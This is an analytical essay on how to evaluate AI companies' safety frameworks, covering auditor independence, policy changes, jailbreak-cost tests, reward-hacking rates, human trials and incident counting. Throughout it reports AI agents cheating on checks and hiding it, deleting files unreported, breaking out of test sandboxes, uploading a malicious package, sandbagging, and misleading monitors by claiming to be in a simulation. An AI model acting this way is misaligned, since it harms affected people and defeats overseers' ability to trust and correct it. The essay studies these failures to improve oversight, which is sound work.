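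An auditor can conclude almost nothing from such a small difference from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's broader assessment, published the same day, put Anthropic's progress in capabilities at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Given that uncertainty, the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold is around a half. Whether it followed its policy therefore depends on what the policy requires when nobody knows if the threshold has been reached. The rule OpenAI applied to Astra was that a company must act if it cannot rule the capability out. Under that rule, Anthropic had reached the threshold.

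Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was more definite. She compared METR's assessment with the version of the policy in force since July and concluded that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That version requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI caused the increase. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had stated in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In the amended prospectus of 10 November, it stated that it had met it. METR's findings were published between the two and may have contributed to the change, although Anthropic gave a different reason.

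It is less clear what the company must do once a model crosses the threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised under version 3.0 to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, but it describes those goals as non-binding. An auditor could therefore confirm that a model had crossed the threshold and still have very little to check afterwards.

The public also has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers learn more than they usually do about how much is missing. But they can't check METR's inference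 from the redacted evidence, and METR warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In both reviews, the private material was less reassuring than the public version. Two cases from one company are limited evidence, but an evaluator with only the public documents should probably assume that the full record looks somewhat worse.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges bases part of the argument on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with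 comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

The next complaint is about METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. It has also received ten million dollars from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

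The objections about size and power are stronger, because they would hold even if METR's staff had never met anyone at Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this.

Gyges wrote before either of the autumn reviews, so they offer a partial test. In METR's favour, a reviewer that was merely protecting its friends would hardly have called the company's report far from adequate, or suggested that a threshold had been crossed just as the company was preparing to sell shares. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times, and a reviewer anxious to keep its access might well do that and limit its criticism to the details. The veto also makes the October review harder to interpret. Anthropic didn't use it, but under such terms the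 public sees only the reviews that a company allows, and might not learn that one had been blocked.

Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of cash helps it meet the financial part. Operational independence is more doubtful for any group that needs desks, equipment and data that the company can take back. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and losing several evaluators would be harder to hide than losing one. Only a law could make the access irrevocable, and Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

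#### Cotra's case for evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. A claim can be verified only if it is precise enough to be true or false, and she argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' statements about losing control of AI are far too vague for that. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

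She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they could. Other companies could then copy the methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less from speed, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, because even a lenient investigator would have to show its evidence.

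If the evidence is public, it matters less who collected it, which would ease the dispute over METR's friendships. Cotra concedes that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but they would no longer have to trust the evaluators' judgment. They would also have to trust that the company had not chosen which evidence the public could see. Her standard has already proved hard to meet. Six weeks after her essay, METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, and suggests that Congress should obtain the full version. A legislature or regulator could check the reasoning without revealing it to competitors, although the public would then have to trust the regulator.

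Cotra's argument is convincing for the largest questions, such as whether a model is misaligned. It applies much less to whether a company published a report on time, kept a classifier running or showed the full text to its staff. Those claims are already precise, so an auditor can start checking them before the science matures. The danger is that the audit will cover what is easy to verify and readers will think a clean result also settles whether the model is misaligned, which nobody knows how to determine.

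### Complying by changing the policy

If a company cannot keep a commitment, it can weaken or remove it. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in stages. The original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second also allowed this if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. GovAI lists other changes made at the same time.

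| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights from theft by states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Make an affirmative case that risks are acceptable | No commitment to make that case |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels ahead | Set out for one level ahead |

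Anthropic gave its reasons openly. The thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

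These reasons are respectable, but a company that found its promises inconvenient would probably give the same ones. Mowshowitz argues more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to accept the change. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and it saw that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards. It also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

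A simple adherence score doesn't show whether a company has removed commitments from its framework, whatever its reasons. Suppose a framework contains 20 commitments and the company keeps 17 of them, for a score of 85%. If it then deletes the three it broke, its score rises to 100% even though its practices haven't changed.

An evaluator can guard against this by scoring the company's conduct twice, against the version in force when it made each decision and against the version from a year before. The comparison shows every promise the company deleted or weakened, and how close the company was to having to honour it. Evaluators need to keep making this comparison after version 3.0, because Anthropic has continued to change its policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and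 biological weapons, the dates each report covers, the scope of redactions, and the rules for governance and review.

### When a missing audit proves nothing

Public evidence of compliance can be scarce even when the law requires disclosure. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias each year, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

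Employers with no audit on their websites may be breaking the law, or they may have concluded that it doesn't apply to them. It applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers have wide discretion in deciding whether theirs does. If the law covered 5% of the 391 employers, the 18 published audits would mean that about 92% of those covered had complied. If it covered half, the figure would be 9%. The researchers couldn't tell which was closer to the truth. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the usual rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, possibly because employers with worse results had decided that they were exempt.

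New York City's enforcement agency examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025). The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

AI companies have similar discretion under their own frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and the company has significantly redacted the report, but Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. If no review appears, an outsider cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or decided that the promise did not apply. A framework could remove much of this doubt by requiring the company to publish, for each model, which commitments it considers inapplicable and its evidence. An auditor could then check whether the evidence justified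 not acting on those commitments.

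## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A company can run a classifier exactly as its framework requires, and the classifier can still miss the requests it is supposed to catch. Testers can check for this by attacking the classifier. They can do this in weeks and measure the result, whereas catastrophes are too rare to count. But the result is a surrogate outcome, which is measured in place of the harm that matters because it is quicker or easier to observe.

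### When a surrogate misleads

In a famous case from medicine, suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack failed as a surrogate for saving lives. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical paper on drug research, recounts the reasoning behind it. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. A drug that suppressed the extra beats was therefore expected to save lives.

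The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats prevent deaths. The researchers enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. They gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, they stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of another drug ended in 1992 for the same reason, although that drug had also suppressed the extra beats.

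A surrogate measure is trustworthy only if changing it also changes the harm it stands for. Doctors had good reason to think that extra heartbeats helped cause death, and they may have been right, but these drugs suppressed the extra beats while making the remaining rhythm disturbances more lethal.

Safeguards can have side effects too. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test of refusals, but it would also refuse to help a hospital fix a flaw in its network. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces a safety index that scores models on both harmless and harmful requests, with more weight on the harmful ones. Good test results might also lead a company to release a more capable model than it otherwise would have.

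*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending CAST's findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial never covered. A surrogate measure can likewise be sound for one threat and useless for another, so an evaluator has to ask, for each test, how the thing it measures leads to harm.

### The cost of defeating a safeguard

Someone who wants to misuse a model, for example to get help with a weapon, has to get past its safeguards, so it matters how hard that is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models by what an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack, and ran several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions for each model. It looked for what it calls universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests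 in a domain such as cybersecurity. Counting only these makes sense because an attacker with a serious project needs many answers.

FAR.AI spent $58 developing an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, and an attack for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Bypassing the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000, about 240 times the cost for Grok.

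That estimate is a lower bound for one method of attack, and it assumes an attacker who puts in little effort. On some models, expert attackers could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group, so the result is better evidence about amateurs than about states. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. According to FAR.AI, other developers already use defences against every weakness it found, so a model that fails lacks protections known to be feasible.

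Real attackers also adapt, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warns that such lists create a false sense of security. He describes public contests run by Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI security. Attackers in these contests succeeded against all 50 agents they faced, which came from ten developers, and caused about one violation in every 25 conversations.

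An average success rate hides the most dangerous attackers. In the November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and got past a safeguard with 2.8% of them. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each.

Persistence matters as well as skill. In Gray Swan's own tests of safeguards against biological misuse, a single attempt succeeded with probability 2.9% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of fifty would succeed is

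1 − (1 − 0.029)⁵⁰ = 77%

for Astra and 96% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that fails often fails again when someone rewords it, which lowers these figures, but attackers also learn from failures, which raises them. In any case, a safeguard that stops 97% of attempts may not stop 97% of attackers, and the chain from text to harm depends on the attackers.

The tests cover harm from one company's models, but as FAR.AI itself points out, an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. Raising the cost of breaking the strongest model from $14,000 to $140,000 may do little to reduce total harm as long as a comparable model can be broken for $58.

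### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan also tests for failures that involve no attacker, such as reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to pass the check on a task, or oversteps a limit, instead of doing the work properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

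| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan has a conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

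Deleting a file is far less serious than causing a catastrophe. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states the assumption that connects them. Some evidence supports it. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, and OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark when they attacked Hugging Face in July. So cheating may well be a warning sign, but reducing how often a model cheats doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. A developer could train a model not to cheat in scenarios like Gray Swan's and leave the underlying tendency intact, much as the heart drugs removed the extra beats. This is harder because Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private.

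The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on who measures it and how. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published the same month, reports an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved it. An earlier audit of a related benchmark had put the figure at 3.4%, and NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined. These studies covered different models and used different denominators, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and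 are not absolute claims about any model.

In Kouremetis's study, instructing models with the strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) partly addresses the problem of detecting cheating. It builds known opportunities to cheat into each task, so a program can record whether the agent took one, without relying on human inspectors or AI judges.

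Even an accurate cheating rate for one agent may not apply to a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if the record showed the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. Companies increasingly deploy agents in groups, so testing single agents could badly understate the problem.

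### Trials with people

A dangerous answer does harm only if someone can use it. Randomized trials come closer to measuring whether people can. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI model, then compare how many succeed.

In the Active Site trial of laboratory novices, about four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with about five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence against the median forecast of 27%, but it can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the novices' chances of success.

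*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials under five principles. The outcome should reflect the ability that matters, not something easier to score. The difference between the groups should come from the AI model. The researchers should state which people, tasks and models the result applies to, collect enough data to support their conclusions, and document the study so others can repeat it.

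Some of the threats it lists are specific to AI. People in the group without AI may use it anyway, which shrinks the difference between the groups and makes the model look safer than it is. The developer may also update the model partway through the study. The guidelines treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not AI in general, which is a serious limitation when a new model can be released before the results are published.

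They also recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two groups, *z*₁ depends on the significance level and *z*₂ on the desired chance of detecting the effect. Suppose a safeguard halves the share of novices who succeed, from 20% to 10%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this. At 0.05 they need about 200 people per group, and at 0.005 about 330. The Active Site trial had fewer than 80 in each.

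A trial that compares people with and without access to a model measures how dangerous the model is. To measure what a safeguard achieves, researchers would have to give one group the model with the safeguard on and another group the same model with it off. That comparison would come closer to measuring real harm than a count of blocked prompts does, since some people who get past a filter will still fail at the task. It would still be a surrogate for real harm, because volunteers working on a harmless substitute task may be less determined or less skilled than a terrorist.

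### Do better-rated frameworks go with better test results?

If SaferAI's scores for written frameworks reflect safety at all, companies with higher scores should do better in tests. The table adds results from AIR, a Stanford HELM benchmark that gives models a score of up to 1 across four groups of risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists these results.

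| Company | SaferAI score | FAR.AI test, July 2026 | HELM AIR, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Held | 0.90 |
| OpenAI | 33% | Held | 0.93 |
| Meta | 21% | Not tested | 0.71 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Fell for under $300 | 0.74 |
| xAI | 16% | Fell for $58 | 0.40 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | Not tested | 0.79 |
| Z.ai | No framework | Not tested | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | Not tested | 0.48 |

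In FAR.AI's test, the models whose safeguards held came from the two companies with the highest SaferAI scores. There are six ways to pick two companies out of four, so chance alone would produce this split one time in six. Grok was also the cheapest to defeat, and xAI has the lowest score of the four. Chance would produce both matches one time in twelve. This is suggestive, but it could still be a coincidence, and SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025 while FAR.AI tested models from 2026.

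Among the five companies with frameworks, the Stanford results also tend to rise with SaferAI's scores. The rank correlation is 0.8, and one at least that high would occur by chance one time in fifteen. But Alibaba Cloud, which has no framework, scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI, which has one, scored lower than all three companies without one. The companies with a framework average 0.74 and those without average 0.61, a modest gap based on very few companies.

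Stanford's other safety benchmark shows much smaller differences between companies. *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports average scores between 0.84 and 0.98 for six companies' models. Most of the component tests are so easy that every company does well. On HarmBench, the component with the widest spread, scores run from 0.40 for xAI to 0.98 for OpenAI, with Google DeepMind at 0.65. Evaluators comparing safeguards should look at the hardest component and ignore the average.

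#### Two models under one framework

Gray Swan's results show why a match between ratings and tests is weak evidence about frameworks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, although the same company's framework governs both. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap of 54.8 percentage points, which would be about five times its standard error even if each model had only 25 independent results. The gap is also larger than the 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, whose developers have very different frameworks.

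So something other than the framework has a large effect. It may be the type of model. *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (Oberoi, 2026) describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as relatively inexpensive and as Google's third Flash model in six weeks. Price can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of runs, barely more than Astra. Google may have had less time to correct the behaviour because it was releasing models so quickly, or it may have trained its two models differently. Anthropic's cheating rate also changed between models, falling from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

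The framework may not cover cheating, since a model could cheat on most of its tasks without crossing a capability threshold. If it doesn't, the cheating rate is a poor test of the framework, whichever company does better. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures whether hidden instructions in documents or web pages can hijack an agent.

#### Money and staff

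As with the AI Safety Index, the pattern in FAR.AI's results could be due to the companies' money and staff, not their frameworks. But total wealth fits the results poorly, because Google is far richer than Anthropic and breaking the safeguards on Google's model still cost under $300. The amount a company chooses to spend on safeguards fits better, since FAR.AI attributes the strongest defences it tested to more than a year of steady investment.

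That investment may itself be an effect of the framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI spent the money because its framework required stronger safeguards above a threshold, the framework worked through the spending, and a study that adjusted for the spending would hide the framework's effect. If the company spent it because it feared lawsuits or wanted business customers, the framework deserves little credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FAR.AI's split would occur with probability 0.7 if frameworks had driven the spending and 0.6 if other motives had. The likelihood ratio would be 1.17, which would raise the probability that frameworks were responsible from 50% to 54%.

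Budgets and internal memos from when the safeguards were developed would help show whether the framework led to them, more than another leaderboard would. So would tests of several models from one company, some above a capability threshold and some just below it. If safeguards became much stronger at the threshold, where the framework requires it, the change would be hard to attribute to the company's general wealth.

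### What good behaviour can't establish

All of these tests observe what a model does, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in use, or perform badly on purpose to appear below a capability threshold and avoid triggering the stronger safeguards. Developers look for this behavior, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

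Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims. Laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. But a model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that never had one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two.

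The argument is strongest if the model never gives itself away. Suppose instead that a model with a hidden aim recognizes 90% of tests and gives itself away in half of the others, while a model without one always passes. The model with the hidden aim then passes a single test with probability 0.95, so one pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. A hundred passes in independent tests would have a ratio of about 169, which is strong evidence that the model has no hidden aim. But the tests probably aren't independent. A model that recognizes one artificial office will recognize the next one by the same clues, and testers can't know whether any of their scenarios fooled it. Realistic and varied tests therefore have some value even for detecting hidden aims, but nobody can say how much.

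Seth and Sankarapu propose supplementing behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. They cite work in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators generally lack the access to run such probes. Even with those error rates, if only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99% of the answers a probe flags will be honest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the study of models' internals is not yet mature enough to settle the question either.

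They also concede that behavioural evidence is often adequate for narrower claims, such as those about demographic bias or robustness to specified attacks. A single demonstration can establish that a model has a dangerous capability, though a failed demonstration doesn't prove that the capability is absent.

FAR.AI's measure of cost could support this narrower kind of claim. A company could promise in its framework that nobody using a named toolkit will find a universal jailbreak for less than a stated sum, and commit to withholding the model if a tester does.

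## Counting harms and near misses

The most direct way to find out whether a framework reduces harm is to count the harm. This kind of study, called an outcome evaluation, needs a definition of the harm, a denominator (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur), a comparison group or period without the framework, and consistent reporting throughout. The AI incidents that came to light in 2026 show how hard each of these is to get.

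### What to count, and what to divide it by

Starting in mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. An evaluator could count this as no incidents, one incident or more than 15,000. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode fits neither category cleanly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events.

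Companies also group events differently. One of OpenAI's published cases covers 27 sets of notes in which a model in training wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of those incidents covers four separate runs against the same target.

An incident's category can also change after the event. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it attributed them to misalignment, finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. This change would add three to a count of misalignment incidents without any new incidents having occurred.

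An incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 2 per 100,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and by then knew of four incidents, or less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, even though the models had not become safer.

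The best denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had the chance and some reason to break out. Nobody outside Anthropic knows that number. Casar, a US congressman, asked the company which models, dates and types of test the scan of 141,006 runs had covered, and how often in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorized container. He wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered the first question and had not addressed the second.

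### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No company has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks address. To see how much this proves, suppose that every company has the same probability *p* of causing one in any year, and that the years are independent. The probability of no catastrophe in *n* company-years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

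(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

METR found twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. If we generously assume that each has had one for two years, they have 24 company-years between them. With no catastrophes in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 12.5% a year for each company, and the exact equation gives 11.7%. At that rate the twelve companies would together cause more than one catastrophe a year on average, so the lack of catastrophes rules out only rates that hardly anyone thinks are plausible.

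Showing that the rate of catastrophe is below one in a thousand per company-year would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 250 years for twelve companies. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but a year without a catastrophe with 2024 models is little evidence about the risk from 2027 models.

These bounds apply to the risk itself, and a framework's effect on that risk is even harder to detect. No company has caused a catastrophe, with or without a framework. Suppose a working framework halves the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The probability of 24 company-years without a catastrophe would then be 0.89 if frameworks work and 0.79 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 1.13, which would raise the probability that frameworks work from 50% to 53%.

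### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did little or none. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so evaluators can learn from them sooner, though it may still take longer than they would like.

Suppose a company has 20 near misses in the year before it adopts a framework and 10 in the year after. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 30 near misses would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. Thirty coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. This halving is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

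An evaluator is just as likely to make the opposite mistake and miss a real improvement. If the framework halved the rate from 20 incidents a year to 10, an evaluator comparing one year with the next would fail to detect the change more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, the evaluator needs to expect about 46 incidents in the first period and 23 in the second.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that incidents are independent, which they often aren't. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. If a fault typically produces two incidents, a fall from 20 incidents to 10 is a fall from 10 faults to 5, and the p-value rises to 0.30.

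### When better detection hides an improvement

Suppose the actual number of incidents at a company falls from 100 one year to 50 the next, while better monitoring raises the share it detects from 30% to 60%. The company would report 30 incidents in both years. If it had detected 90% in the second year, it would have reported 45, and the framework would appear to have made things worse.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, but that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In response to these and other incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should reduce the number of incidents. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should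 increase the share it finds. The published count doesn't show how large either effect is.

Delays in discovering incidents can make recent months look safer than they were. A chart of the 19 cases by date would show a peak in May and June and then a decline, which a reader might credit to the new controls. But all four cases the company added in October had happened in June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. With delays that long, many autumn incidents would not yet have appeared on the chart. An evaluator can correct for this by counting only the incidents that a company finds within, say, 90 days of their occurrence, and leaving out any month that ended less than 90 days ago.

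#### Deciding what to publish

A company may never disclose an incident it detects. OpenAI knew about the German wiki for weeks before outside researchers exposed it, and said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar incidents is reasonable when choosing examples for a research paper, but it makes a count useless, because a company would stop reporting the most common kind of incident.

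OpenAI has since changed its rules. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues decide against disclosure. OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving other organizations, will take longer.

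Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the process is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases. But it is a clear improvement on the earlier disclosures, which OpenAI itself called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The change also means that evaluators cannot compare counts from before and after 16 September 2026.

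If two companies have the same safeguards, the one that searches harder for harms and near misses will record more of them. A regulator or customer who treats a low count as a sign of safety therefore gives companies a reason to search less.

#### Estimating how much a company misses

An evaluator who knew the detection rate could divide the reported count by it to get the true number of incidents. One way to estimate the rate is to plant staged incidents in the logs and see what share the company's monitors find. Another is to search the same records twice by different methods and see how many incidents both searches find.

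Anthropic's widened search allows a rough version of the second method. After discovering an incident from January that its first scan had missed, the company ran an automated filter over the 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million the filter flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but less so than the enormous number of transcripts makes it seem. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 47%. Even that is probably too high, because the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

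The incidents that are hardest to detect may also be the worst. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

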